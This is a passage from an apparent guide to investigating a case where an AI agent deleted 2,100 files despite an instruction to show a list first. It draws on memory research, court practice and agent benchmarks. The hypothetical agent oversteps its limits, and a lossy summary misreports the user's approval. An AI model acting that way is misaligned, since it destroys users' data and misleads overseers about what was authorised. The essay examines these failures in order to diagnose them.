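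The summarizer may have reworded the condition, so a search for "show me the list" can miss it. If the summary contains a line such as "Show the user a list before each batch of deletions," the condition survived, and compaction can't explain what happened. If the summary contains only the goal, the number of files deleted so far and the folders still to search, the condition was lost.

The line might instead be "User reviewed the list and approved; continue deleting duplicates." Here the summarizer has interpreted "Fine, carry on" as approval for the whole job, which the principal disputes. Someone searching for "list" in a hurry would find this line and might conclude that the condition had survived. An agent working from it would have no reason to think it needed to ask anything.

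On some systems, nobody can do this check by reading the summary. OpenAI's guide to compaction describes an encrypted item that carries the earlier state forward and isn't meant for people to interpret. Some original messages may remain readable beside it, as a user's message does in a sample response from OpenAI. A forum thread, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, quotes documentation stating that all earlier user messages are kept word for word, but the current guide states only that the new context can include items from the old one. If the message from day 1 is still readable there, the agent had it. Otherwise, there is no way to tell by reading whether the encrypted item contains the condition.

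A developer who has kept the encrypted item could resume from a copy of it, with the deletion tool disconnected, to see whether the agent offers a list before the next batch. It would be best to do this many times, because a single cautious run wouldn't show that the condition had survived. In the inbox experiment, agents that had lost the condition still deleted nothing in 47 of 75 sessions.

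## Judge what a remembered gist can establish

The phrase "nothing would go unseen" isn't in the log, but it may still be an accurate memory of the gist. Some parts of a remembered agreement are much more reliable than others, and memory research gives a fairly good idea of which ones.

### Two traces of one sentence

People forget exact wording quickly. In a 1967 experiment, 96 people listened to recorded passages and judged whether a test sentence was identical to one they had heard. When tested immediately, they were good at noticing every kind of change. After another 80 syllables of the passage, perhaps 20 seconds of speech, they were close to chance at noticing a change of form, such as from active to passive, but they still noticed changes of meaning.

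Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna, holds that people form, store, retrieve and forget verbatim and gist memories separately and roughly in parallel. *A new intuitionism* (Reyna, 2012) presents this as the theory's central claim. Someone who reads "Show me the list before you delete anything" stores one record, or trace, of the words and how they looked on the screen, and at the same time stores another of a meaning like "I get to check first". The theory therefore rejects the natural explanation that people use the words to work out the meaning and then discard the words.

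A trace of meaning can exist without a trace of form, and vice versa. When "doctor" appears on a screen too briefly for people to take it in, they still respond faster to "nurse" afterwards. Nonsense syllables leave a trace of their form but have no meaning to store.

Reyna also describes experiments that she ran with Kiernan in the 1990s. People read sentences and later judged which ones they had seen. The test also included paraphrases and inferences that they hadn't seen. If people derived the gist from the words, those who recognized a sentence should have been more likely to accept its paraphrase. They weren't shortly after reading, but they were a week later, because by then they were using gist to judge both. When the researchers repeated the sentences and tested people sooner, those who recognized a sentence were less likely to accept its paraphrase, because they remembered the exact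 sentence and used it to reject the paraphrase.

So a principal who misquotes the message from day 1 may still have its meaning right, because losing the verbatim trace doesn't damage the gist. The same results also imply that a principal who is shown the real message and says, "Yes, that's what I wrote," may be recognizing only its meaning, and after two weeks might say the same of a paraphrase. The original words are still the best cue for any remaining verbatim memory, while a question like "What did we agree about checking?" is more likely to bring back the gist.

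### What fades and what lasts

In *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall* (Sacripante, Logie and colleagues, 2022), 232 people listened to two short stories and retold them after delays of up to a month. In one story, a father and son ride a bicycle down a hill, find that the brakes don't work, and hit a tree. The crash and the father's attempt to brake counted as gist, while the fact that he used "his shoes" counted as a peripheral detail. People remembered more of the gist from the start and forgot the details faster, whether or not they had retold the story in between.

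*Tracking the relation between gist and item memory* found a similar pattern in memory for positions on a screen. After one to two months, people were worse at placing individual items but not measurably worse at finding the center of the whole group.

Not every study finds different rates of forgetting. Sacripante and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment that tested memory for several levels of a passage, from its main character down to the wording of sentences. People remembered some levels better than others but forgot them all at about the same rate. Assuming that people remember gist better is therefore safer than assuming any particular rate of forgetting. Peripheral details also differ from wording, because a detail such as "with his shoes" has a meaning of its own. In the file case, the principal may have remembered "clean up the drive" as the gist of day 1 and the list as a detail of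 how to do it. If they were worried about losing files, the check may have been the gist instead.

On a memory test soon after reading, someone who correctly recognizes a sentence relies mostly on the verbatim trace, which won't last, while someone who wrongly accepts a paraphrase relies on the gist, which may. If both take the test again a week later, the person who was wrong is more likely to repeat their answer.

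In *Are Children's False Memories More Persistent than their True Memories?* (1995), Brainerd, Reyna and Brandse tested this prediction in three experiments on 5- and 8-year-olds. The results fitted the theory, which predicts that children's false memories will hold up well over time and that, under specific conditions, children will be less likely to forget them than their true memories. According to Reyna, the effect disappeared with nonsense syllables, which have no gist to sustain a false memory. She concludes that, other things being equal, truthful witnesses will be less consistent across interviews than witnesses with a false memory that fits the gist. So it would be a mistake to believe the principal just because their story never changes.

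Adults show the pattern too. Brainerd, Gomes and Moran (2014), in *The Two Recollections*, averaged results from four articles on memory for word lists, objects in rooms and events in narratives. After a correction for guessing, acceptance of things people had really seen or heard fell from 0.71 on an immediate test to 0.55 on a delayed one. Acceptance of similar things they hadn't seen or heard rose from 0.42 to 0.52, so the gap shrank from 0.29 to 0.03. But these articles were illustrations, so the average doesn't estimate what usually happens, and false memories rose in only four of their seven comparisons. *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm*, a systematic review of experiments with word lists, found that true and false memories could each fall, stay level or rise over a delay. It also found that false memories can appear within 3 or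 4 seconds, so even a prompt complaint may be inaccurate.

The study most relevant to instructions tested how people remember things they were told were absent. In *There was not, they did not*, Maciuszek and Polczyk (2017) played students a 170-word description of a house, with sentences such as "There is a living room in the house, but there is no porch". The description said that six objects were in the house and six were not, and it didn't mention another six. The students marked each of the 18 objects as present or not, either immediately or a week later.

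| Objects in the description | Marked "present" immediately (of 6) | Marked "present" after a week (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Said to be there | 5.08 | 3.58 |
| Said not to be there | 1.66 | 3.01 |
| Not mentioned | 1.82 | 1.84 |

After a week, the students were almost as likely to remember an object that the description had ruled out as one that was really there. One explanation is that people remember the porch but forget the "no" attached to it. Maciuszek and Polczyk caution that merely mentioning an object might have the same effect. Which explanation is right matters little in a dispute over instructions, because an exception has to mention the thing it excludes. A principal who wrote "but leave the archive folder alone" could sincerely remember, two weeks later, that the archive was part of the job.

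### Separating the traces in an experiment

When someone says "Yes, I read that", they may be remembering the words, recognizing the meaning or guessing. Conjoint recognition is a method for estimating how much each contributes to such answers. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* (Liu and Brainerd, 2026) describes it in full.

Suppose that people read a set of messages that includes "Show me the list before you delete anything". The test contains that sentence (old), a sentence like "Let me check the files before they go" (new but similar), and one like "Book the small meeting room" (new and unrelated). Different groups answer under different instructions:

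- V, for verbatim: accept only sentences you read.
- G, for gist: accept only new sentences that resemble one you read.
- VG: accept both kinds.

The model then describes what can happen in a person's memory when a test sentence appears. Each symbol is a probability.

| Symbol | What happens |
|---|---|
| I, identity | An old sentence brings back the exact memory of itself |
| E, erroneous recollection rejection | Failing that, an old sentence brings back the exact memory of a related old sentence, so the person takes it for a new one |
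| R, recollection rejection | A similar sentence brings back the exact memory of the old one it resembles |
| P, phantom recollection | Failing that, a similar sentence brings back a gist so strong that the person seems to remember reading it |
| S, semantic familiarity | Failing all of these, the meaning of the sentence feels familiar |
| b, bias | Nothing comes back, and the person guesses yes |

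S has separate values for old and similar sentences, and b has one for each instruction, which makes nine parameters. Researchers usually set b equal for G and VG. The model then has fewer parameters than measured rates, so its fit can be tested.

To shorten the equations, let F = S + (1 − S)b. This is the probability that a person says yes when they have only familiarity or a guess to go on. The probability of accepting each kind of sentence is then:

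| Instruction | Old sentence | Similar sentence | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | I + (1 − I)(1 − E)F | (1 − R)P + (1 − R)(1 − P)F | b |
| G | (1 − I)E + (1 − I)(1 − E)F | R + (1 − R)(1 − P)F | b |
| VG | I + (1 − I)E + (1 − I)(1 − E)F | R + (1 − R)P + (1 − R)(1 − P)F | b |

The method works because the same memory can lead to different answers under different instructions. When shown the similar sentence, a person who remembers the exact original says no under V and yes under G. A person with a phantom recollection thinks they read the similar sentence itself, so they say yes under V and no under G. A person who finds the sentence only vaguely familiar says yes under both.

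In an invented example, people accept the similar sentence 30% of the time under V, 70% under G and 80% under VG, and never accept an unrelated one, so b is 0 and F equals S. Subtracting the V rate from the VG rate gives R = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. Subtracting the G rate from the VG rate gives (1 − R)P = 0.10, so P = 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20. The V equation becomes 0.30 = 0.10 + 0.40S, so S = 0.50. People wrongly believed they had read the sentence in 30% of cases under V. A third of those cases came from phantom recollection and the rest from familiarity.

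Suppose a week passes and R falls from 0.50 to 0.25, while P and S stay the same. Under V, the rate becomes 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.45. The gist is no stronger than before, but false acceptance has risen from 30% to 45% because people have lost exact memories that would have corrected them.

### Correcting a false memory, and reliving one

Recollection rejection is this kind of correction. *Recollection rejection* (Brainerd, Reyna and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of a person who encountered the word "couch" and later has to judge "sofa". The meaning fits, but if "sofa" reminds them of "couch", they can reject "sofa". People seem to do this often. *The Two Recollections* compares ordinary tests with tests in which people may accept similar items as well as old ones. After a correction for guessing, acceptance of similar items averaged 0.26 in the ordinary tests and 0.47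 in the others, which suggests that people had been using exact memories to reject them in the ordinary tests.

A principal who objects, "No, I wrote 'the list', not 'each list'," before seeing the log would give good evidence that some verbatim memory had survived. Few people could do this on day 15. Liu and Brainerd mention long delays as one circumstance in which experiments often fail to detect any recollection rejection. The form of the question also matters. They reanalyzed 176 experimental conditions from studies that used a simplified test, in which people label each item as old, similar or new. The test did separate verbatim from gist memory, but its format made recollection rejection harder.

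Phantom recollection is more troublesome, because the person seems to relive something that never happened. The best-known demonstration uses lists of related words, such as "note, sound, piano, sing", that leave out the obvious theme word, "music". *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* cites a study in which people accepted the missing words as having been on the list 81% of the time. People also report consciously remembering such words about as often as words that were on the list.

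These false memories can include true details. Brainerd and colleagues describe experiments in which a male voice read medical terms and a female voice read the names of furniture. People who falsely remembered hearing "doctor" often remembered the male voice too. The principal could likewise clearly remember typing "I want to see everything" at a particular desk on a particular morning, even though they never typed that sentence. The desk and the morning might come from their memory of typing the real message.

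According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of funded research projects, fuzzy-trace theory predicts phantom recollection when events repeatedly evoke the same familiar meaning and the false item is an especially good cue for that meaning. A two-week task could meet both conditions if the principal thought about supervising the agent every time it sent an update, since "nothing would go unseen" nearly states that theme. But one instruction about a list is very different from a dozen words about music, so the 81% can't be used as an estimate here.

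Composing an instruction and caring about it may make a principal's memory of it more vivid, but may also make false memories more likely. Brainerd and colleagues list experiments in which generating words instead of reading them, paying full attention and using emotional material all made true memories more vivid but also increased false ones. Repeating the items increased vivid memories and reduced false ones. A principal who had asked for lists in four separate messages would therefore be a better witness to the wording than one who had asked once but felt strongly about it.

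### Other explanations of false memory

Psychologists who accept these findings still disagree about what produces a false memory, and their theories suggest different places to look for its origin.

According to the source-monitoring framework, described in *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, people infer a memory's source from its qualities. If it has the kind of detail that real events usually leave, they assume the event happened. The principal may have thought "I'll see everything anyway" while typing on day 1 and later mistaken the thought for part of the message. *False memories in forensic psychology* adds that such mistakes are more likely when the false information is plausible and fits what the person already knows. A request to check files before deletion would certainly meet both conditions.

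Source monitoring differs from fuzzy-trace theory most clearly over suggestions from other people. In *The Distinctions of False and Fuzzy Memories*, Schooler (1998) found that fuzzy-trace theory helps explain why people falsely recognize related words, but is less useful for misinformation effects, in which people adopt a false detail they encountered after the event. If a colleague had asked the principal, "Surely you told it to show you everything?" before the principal complained, source monitoring would probably be the better guide.

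The activation and monitoring account explains false memories by associations between words. "Bed", "tired" and "wake" activate "sleep" while a person studies the list, and the person later fails to notice that they only thought of it. This account predicts that false memories depend on how strongly the items are associated, while fuzzy-trace theory predicts that they depend on a shared meaning. In *An Associative-Activation Theory of Children's and Adults' Memory Illusions*, Howe, Wimmer and colleagues compared the effects of association and shared meaning in three experiments with children and adults. Reyna objects that associations don't predict the stability of false memories over time, though she is defending her own theory. One dispute about an agent can't show which theory is right, because "list", "check" and "delete" are associated and also share a theme.

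Schema theories hold that people rebuild a memory from its meaning and from their knowledge of what is typical, so they should fill gaps with typical details. The house experiment offers some support. After a week, students marked as present 2.56 of six unmentioned objects that are typical of a house, such as lamps and mirrors, but only 1.17 of six untypical ones, such as a sauna or a crane. A principal who reviews every deletion in their other work might therefore "remember" arranging to do the same here. The experiments by Reyna and Kiernan are harder to explain this way. Memory of a sentence and acceptance of its paraphrase were unrelated at first but linked a week later, and a single process of rebuilding from meaning gives no reason to expect that change.

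*Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* (Parks, Yonelinas and Wahlheim, 2026) combines several research traditions in one model. Its processes of false recollection, false familiarity and recollection rejection closely resemble P, S and R. But familiarity varies in strength instead of being either present or absent, so the model also predicts confidence. Parks and colleagues assume that people are highly confident both when they falsely recollect something and when they correctly reject it. If that's right, the principal's certainty doesn't help tell a phantom recollection from a real one.

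### What "nothing would go unseen" can establish

The memory is fairly good evidence of purpose. The principal probably wanted to keep some control over what the agent deleted, since this is the kind of meaning that lasts in memory, and the message from day 1 supports it. All of the theories allow for an accurate gist, so the agent can't refute this part of the principal's account by pointing out that the quotation is wrong.

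The remembered gist is much weaker evidence of how far the control extended. "Nothing" covers every file in every batch, and a general rule is easier to remember than its exceptions. Suppose the principal thought on day 1, "I'll check until I trust it", and had come to trust it by the time they said "Fine, carry on". By day 15 they could have remembered the checking but forgotten the "until". The house experiment makes this plausible, although it tested memory for objects, not for conditions on an instruction.

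The log matters even more for numbers. Reyna counts memory for exact numbers as verbatim memory, and a deadline or an age limit on files is exact in the same way. The principal might well remember that only old files were to be deleted, but the log is the place to check whether "old" meant two years or three. A remembered limit of "a few hundred" deletions also needs checking, because it could easily come from the list of 300.

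The memory is least reliable on whether anyone stated the condition. People mistake paraphrases and inferences for sentences they have read, and sometimes vividly remember reading them, so a sincere "I told it so" is weak evidence against a complete log that lacks the sentence. Remarks with social force are an exception. *The accuracy of mothers memories of conversations with their preschool children* (2016) recounts an experiment in which people who had been at a lunch discussion recognized the exact wording of jokes and insults best, and did poorly on ordinary sentences. A principal who remembers writing "touch one more file without asking and I'm unplugging you" may well have the words right, but is less likely to remember the exact wording of an ordinary remark like "Fine, carry on".

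Even an accurate gist is the meaning the principal took from the exchange, which may differ from what the words conveyed. When the principal wrote "Show me the list before you delete anything", they knew what they were afraid of losing, and that fear could have become part of the gist they remember. The agent received only the sentence, so it may have had no way to know what the principal meant, even if the principal remembers that correctly.

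## Take the principal's account and weigh it against the log

Someone has to ask the principal what they remember about day 1 and day 6, because knowing which kinds of memory last doesn't answer that. The principal may know things the log can't contain, such as which files they were afraid of losing or what they told a colleague about the job. But answering questions and reading the log can both change a memory, so the order in which they happen matters.

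### How much of a conversation people recall

To measure memory for conversation, researchers usually record people talking and later ask them to write down everything they remember. They divide the transcript into small units of meaning and count how many each person recalls, in any wording. Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering conversation in group settings*, did this with 20 groups of three young adults. Two people talked for five minutes while the third played computer chess nearby, and they rotated until every pair had talked. All three then watched a 20-minute video and took an unexpected memory test. People recalled 29.8% of what they had said themselves, 22.9% of what the other person had said to them, and 12% of what they had overheard.

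The earlier experiments they review found lower figures.

| Delay before the test | Recalled of own contributions | Recalled of partner's contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 15% | 17% |
| 3 to 4 days | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 1 week | 16.7% | 12.7% |

These rows come from separate studies of different conversations, so they don't show how memory fades over time. They do suggest that people usually remember their own side better, although the seven-minute study and several others found no advantage. One explanation for these exceptions is that people leave their own small talk out of the report because it seems trivial. An instruction about deleting files isn't small talk, so the principal probably remembers their own messages somewhat better than the agent's.

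The principal's chance of remembering a particular instruction may be higher or lower than these percentages. In the 2024 experiment, people were more likely to recall longer remarks and those from early in a conversation. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018), who reviewed this research for use in legal settings, add that mundane remarks are easier to forget than striking ones. "Fine, carry on" is short and mundane, and it came in the middle of the task. If these findings extend to typed messages over two weeks, the principal is more likely to have forgotten it than the request for a list.

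People recall little, but most of what they recall is right. After 20 minutes, 95% of the statements people reported were accurate in gist, excluding their own commentary. The 2018 review found that longer delays don't seem to reduce this kind of accuracy, because people stop reporting details they are no longer sure of. So "I don't remember writing 'carry on'" is very weak evidence that the principal didn't write it, while what the principal does remember deserves more weight.

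The 95% figure comes from chats about music and television with nothing at stake. In the study with a delay of three to four days, only 56% of the statements people attributed to their partner were accurate. The most common errors came from things they had read before the conversation or had inferred without anyone saying them. A principal could similarly remember the agent promising a list for every batch because they had read about approvals on the product's help page, or because the first list seemed to imply that more would follow.

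### John Dean and the White House tapes

The best-known comparison of remembered conversations with a recording comes from the Watergate scandal. In June 1973, John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, told a Senate committee about dozens of meetings held while the White House was covering up its part in a burglary. The committee then learned that Nixon had secretly taped conversations in his office. *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) compares Dean's testimony about two of the meetings with the transcripts.

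Dean was almost entirely wrong about the beginning of the first meeting, in September 1972. He testified that Nixon asked him to sit down, told him he had done a good job, and was pleased that the indictments had gone no higher than Gordon Liddy, a minor figure. Nixon said none of this at that point. Dean also remembered warning that the matter might unravel, but at the meeting he had predicted that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Nixon did praise him later in the meeting, for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean forgot this. Neisser thinks that Dean remembered the meeting as he felt it should have gone.

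He remembered the first hour of the second meeting, in March 1973, much more accurately. In that hour he gave Nixon a report he had prepared in advance and probably went over again afterwards. But he placed Nixon's repeated remarks about finding a million dollars for the burglars in a meeting eight days earlier. He said he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair to make one of them, though the transcript of the earlier meeting contains no such remark.

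Yet Dean was right that there was a cover-up and right about who took part. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for memories like these, which seem to be of one event but represent what many events had in common.

"Nothing would go unseen" could be a repisodic memory, so it is better to search the whole log, both for the remembered sentence and for requests with the same theme. Finding no match in the messages from day 1 would not show that the principal had made it up. If the principal had also asked to check some file names on day 3 and held back a folder on day 9, the memory would have a real basis even if no single message matched it.

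Dean's testimony also shows the risk of pressing people for exact words. When Senator Baker repeatedly asked whether he was quoting Nixon's actual words, Dean at first avoided the question or said he couldn't recall. The questioning probably made him more believable, but as it went on he vouched for phrases that Nixon hadn't used. He also insisted that he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", a word that appears nowhere in the transcript.

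Dean's case is a risky basis for judging how often people who get details wrong are right overall. Neisser chose it knowing that later trials had vindicated Dean, and he suspected that Dean's ambition and the importance of the hearings had distorted his memory more than usual.

### When a preference changes and the memory follows

By June 1973, Dean had good reason to wish he had warned Nixon, and he remembered doing so. The principal on day 15 has good reason to wish they had asked for every list, and may similarly remember asking.

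People can make this mistake about decisions they take very seriously. Sharman, Garry and colleagues (2008), in *False memories for end-of-life decisions*, asked 401 older adults which life-sustaining treatments they would want if they became seriously ill, and asked again a year later. Most of those who had changed their minds remembered their new preference as the one they had given before. The people who would have to decide on their behalf had false memories even more often, in 86% of such cases.

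People who are already ill often change their preferences. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half the patients changed a goal or preference at least once. Among the 15 good-quality studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional interview. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because more interviews give more chances to record a change. Changes were often associated with patients' health, mood, or understanding of their prognosis.

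Someone tidying a shared drive has fewer reasons to change their mind than someone with advancing cancer, so these rates don't apply to the file case. But the principal may have been content with one list on day 1, come to want every list after seeing what the agent deleted, and now sincerely report the second wish as the first. (Which wish should prevail is a question about authority, not memory.)

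It's best to ask the principal "What do you want now?" separately from "What did you want on day 1?" If the two answers are the same, the present wish may have shaped the memory. If the principal answers, "I'd have been happy with one list then, but I'm not now," the memory is more believable because it goes against their own complaint.

### Remembering who contributed what

The principal may also misremember whether an idea was theirs or the agent's. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 184 people in the US and UK. Each person produced five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as ocean plastic waste, and then a sentence elaborating each idea. They did half of the ideas and half of the sentences alone, and the rest with a chatbot. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they recognized,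 they said whether the idea and the wording had each come from working alone or with AI, and how confident they were.

| Source of idea | Source of sentence | Correct about idea | Correct about sentence | Confidence about idea (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

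The accuracy figures are estimates from a statistical model. When people had written their own sentence about a chatbot's idea, they did worse than guessing at whose idea it was, because they usually took it for their own. Their confidence was only about five points lower than when they had done everything themselves, and it was almost no guide to whether they were right.

They also claimed to have worked on 39% of the unfamiliar sentences about problems they had worked on, compared with 18% of those about new problems. The researchers had put distinctive names in the sentences about old problems to keep them from resembling people's own sentences by accident, which may also have made them easier to reject. People still accepted them more often, as they tend to do with false details that fit what they already know.

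Suppose the agent offered on day 1 to prepare a list, and the principal replied, "Show me the list before you delete anything." Two weeks later, the principal might remember the list as entirely their own idea. That mistake would be harmless, since they did give the instruction. A more serious mistake would be to think "it'll send me each batch" and later remember that thought as the agent's promise. Zindulka and colleagues didn't test memory for promises or instructions, but the log can show who wrote a message as long as its speaker labels are right.

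### Why the account should come before the log

In a typical experiment on choice blindness, people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter secretly hands them the other photograph and asks why they chose it. Many people don't notice the switch and give reasons for a choice they never made. Psychologists have also altered eyewitnesses' answers about an event and then shown them the altered answers as their own. Many didn't notice the changes, and some later remembered the event as the altered answers described it.

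An accurate log, unlike an altered statement, can correct the principal's memory of the words without harm. But their memory is also evidence of what they meant, which the log doesn't record, and reading the log could change that memory. If they see "Fine, carry on" directly above 2,100 deletions, they might decide they must have meant the whole job. Or they might notice that "carry on" has no object and become sure they meant only the 300 files. Either way, nobody could tell afterwards whether they had remembered what they meant or inferred it from the log.

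Showing the principal a summary is riskier than showing them the log. If the agent's summary contains "User reviewed the list and approved; continue deleting duplicates", the principal would read an altered version of their own statement, much like the eyewitnesses.

In the file case, the agent has already quoted "carry on" in its reply, so the principal can no longer give an uninfluenced account of day 6. The best substitute is the complaint itself, which the principal wrote before the agent replied. The log should have its exact words and time. It's also still worth telling a principal who has read the agent's self-report that it may be wrong. In one experiment, people watched a silent video of a crime, took a memory test, and then heard a description with some details changed. Those warned that the description was unreliable made fewer errors, whether the warning came before or after they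 heard it.

Taking the principal's account before they see the log provides a dated copy that the log couldn't have influenced. Giving the account first won't protect the memory itself, and may even weaken it. Memory Key's *False memories* lists a 2009 paper titled "Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility".

### Taking the account and comparing it

The first question should be open, such as "What did you and the agent agree about deleting files, and when?" A question like "When you wrote 'carry on', did you mean the whole job?" reveals the log's wording and suggests an answer. An agent with the log in its context could easily ask a leading question like this, so it's safer to have someone who hasn't read the log ask the questions, or to have the principal write the account alone.

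The principal should then mark each item in the account as something they wrote, something the agent wrote, or something they assumed, and rate their confidence in each. According to Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin, people tend to hedge or hesitate when they report something inaccurate, but later questioning can disrupt the link between confidence and accuracy. Confidence is therefore most useful in the first account, though even there it deserves only modest weight. In the AI Memory Gap experiment, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.115 for ideas and 0.218 for sentences, where 1 would be perfect.

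If the principal gives more than one account, the evidence seems to conflict on whether consistency is a sign of accuracy. The 2018 review describes an experiment in which details that people recalled only some of the time were more often wrong. People with less consistent accounts were also less accurate overall, even about the details they always included. But Reyna expects truthful witnesses to be less consistent than those with a false memory that fits the gist. Both could be right. A detail that appears in only some accounts, such as a remembered number of files, is suspect, but the principal could repeat "nothing would go unseen" in every account because it sums up the gist, whether or not anyone said it.

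Only then should the principal see the log, starting with the full messages around each disputed point. Suppose their account had four items:

| What the principal remembers | Confidence | What is in the log | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I asked to see the list before it deleted anything" | 95 | Nearly the same words, on day 1 | Settled |
| "I said I'd see everything" | 90 | No such message | Evidence of purpose, not of a second instruction |
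| "It promised to send the files in batches" | 60 | No such message from the agent | Probably an inference, if the log is complete |
| "I only approved the first 300" | 80 | "Fine, carry on" | Still open, because the words fit this and other meanings |

If the principal changes their account after reading the log, the new version should go beside the original, with its own date. A statement like "I see now that I wrote 'the list', but I was thinking of every list" is reasonable, but it's an interpretation of the log and shouldn't count as a second memory that supports the first.

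### How courts weigh recollection against documents

English judges have had to decide how far to trust honest witnesses whose memories differ from the documents. In *Gestmin SGPS SA v Credit Suisse (UK) Ltd*, a 2013 commercial case, Mr Justice Leggatt wrote that people think their memories are more accurate than they are, and that preparing for trial makes those memories less reliable. Witnesses make a statement, often long after the events, and reread it with other documents months later. Their memories then come to be based on the matters recorded there, "whether they be true or false". He concluded that judges in commercial cases should place little if any reliance on what witnesses recall of conversations, and rely instead on documents and known or probable facts.

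Hill Dickinson's *Encoding of memories, witness and documentary evidence* describes this passage as often guiding English courts and arbitrators. Leggatt repeated it in 2017 in Blue v Ashley, a dispute over whether a businessman had orally agreed to pay millions of pounds. Leggatt thought nearly all the witnesses were honestly stating what they believed.

Other judges have objected to treating the passage as a rule. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *CXB v North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust [2019] EWHC 2053 (QB)* (2019) reports Judge Gore's warning that Gestmin seemed to gain authority because so many judges cited it. Gore pointed out that it isn't a statement of legal principle, and that Leggatt had commented on the nature of memory without expert evidence or an evaluation of the research. The Court of Appeal also limited Gestmin in Kogan v Martin (2019), where it ordered a new trial of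 a dispute over who had written a film script. It held that Gestmin laid down no general principle for assessing evidence, and that judges must still find the facts from all the evidence. A judge who disbelieves a party's sworn account has to explain why.

Leggatt's preference for documents makes sense for an agent's log, which is probably more complete than most people's notes. The 2018 review cites a study of child abuse investigators whose "verbatim" interview notes left out 25% of the relevant details the children gave and 57% of the investigators' own words. A log that has passed the earlier checks should contain both sides of the conversation. The preference doesn't apply to a self-report or a summary, because the model wrote it afterwards.

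Gaps in the log need more care. 33 Bedford Row's *The Importance of Contemporary Documents* notes that a judge may sometimes draw an inference from the absence of a document. If the principal remembers the agent promising batches in the chat, but the complete log has no such promise, it's reasonable to infer that the agent didn't make one. That inference wouldn't work for a conversation with a colleague, because the agent's software had no way to record it.

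When the documents are silent or inconclusive, courts have to examine the witness's state of mind, according to Mondaq's *Fact finding in commercial dispute resolution*. "Fine, carry on" is inconclusive, so the principal's account of what they meant is evidence, though how much a private meaning counts depends on how one interprets the words. Anyone who rejects that account should be able to give a reason, as Kogan requires of judges. They might point to a message from day 8 in which the principal told a colleague that the agent was now handling the rest alone. It isn't enough that the agent has a log and the principal has only a memory.

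## Find when the instruction changed

According to both the log and the principal's account, the principal asked on day 1 to see the list before the agent deleted anything. On day 15 the agent deleted 2,100 files without showing the principal a list. Either the agent broke an instruction that was still in force, or the instruction had changed in between. A timeline helps to find any such change and work out whether it came from the principal or the agent.

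### One line per event

The timeline needs a line for every event that could have changed the instruction, including approvals, compactions, the principal's messages about the job, news that affected the files, and handoffs to a different model. Each line gives the time, the exact words or action, where the evidence is, and what the instruction required afterwards. If the two sides would describe that requirement differently, the line includes both versions.

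It's best to finish the timeline before deciding who was right. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on language models. Before answering a question about a long conversation, a model had to write out the history of each relevant fact, from its first value through each revision, with turn numbers. On 60 cases from the researchers' own benchmark, this raised accuracy by 15.0 to 31.7 percentage points compared with notes of the same length without the history. On 60 cases from an older benchmark, it raised accuracy by 11.7 to 25.0 points for the weaker of two models and made little difference for the stronger one. The older benchmark is probably the better guide, because the researchers designed the method to prevent the errors that the new one provokes.

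### Where a change can come from

A change can come from the principal, from the outside world or from the agent. The examples below are possible variations on the file case.

| Source | Example | Trace in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The principal revises openly | "No need for any more lists" | A message with the new instruction |
| The principal approves by conduct | The agent reports deleting 20 files without a list, and the principal replies only "Thanks" | The report and the reply, but not what the principal understood |
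| The principal changes their mind silently | They come to trust the agent, or start to worry about losing files | None, until they say or do something |
| Circumstances change | A colleague emails to say that the lawyers need the old drafts | The email, but only if the agent opened it |
| The agent loses the instruction | A summary leaves it out | The summary, if people can read it |
| The agent misreads the instruction | It takes "carry on" to cover the whole job | Perhaps a plan or summary that gives the new reading |
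| The agent reweights the instruction | It has both messages in its context but acts only on the newer one | Usually none, apart from the action |

A principal can change their mind without telling the agent, so finding no change in the log is only weak evidence that nothing changed. A silent change of mind should go on the timeline as a range, such as "between day 6 and day 15", unless something outside the log, such as a message to a colleague, narrows it down. The principal's memory can also change while the instruction stays the same, and the first sign of this may be their complaint.

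Even a change made openly to the instructions may not appear in the conversation. In one experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reversed an agent's goal partway through the task by editing its system message, without sending a new message. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Someone reading only the latest system message would think the agent had ignored its instructions from the start. The timeline should therefore include earlier versions of any settings or instruction files, if the software keeps them.

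### Changes that the principal announces

Agents often mishandle revisions even when the user states them. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, measured this with a benchmark called IntentFlux. They took tasks with checkable answers, such as writing code or querying a database, and split each request into a set of separate goals, G. A simulated user then changed the set during a conversation, using three kinds of edit:

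- Add(g): G becomes G ∪ {g}
- Delete(g): G becomes G \ {g}
- Replace(g, g′): G becomes (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}

In the file case, changing the age limit from two years to three would be a replacement, and "No need for any more lists" would be a deletion. If the user later withdrew a constraint, the researchers included it only if obeying it would change the grade.

Each model attempted the same 125 tasks in two conditions. In the clean condition, it received the final request directly. In the drift condition, it had to work out the final request from the conversation, because the user asked for an answer at the end without restating the request. The main measure is

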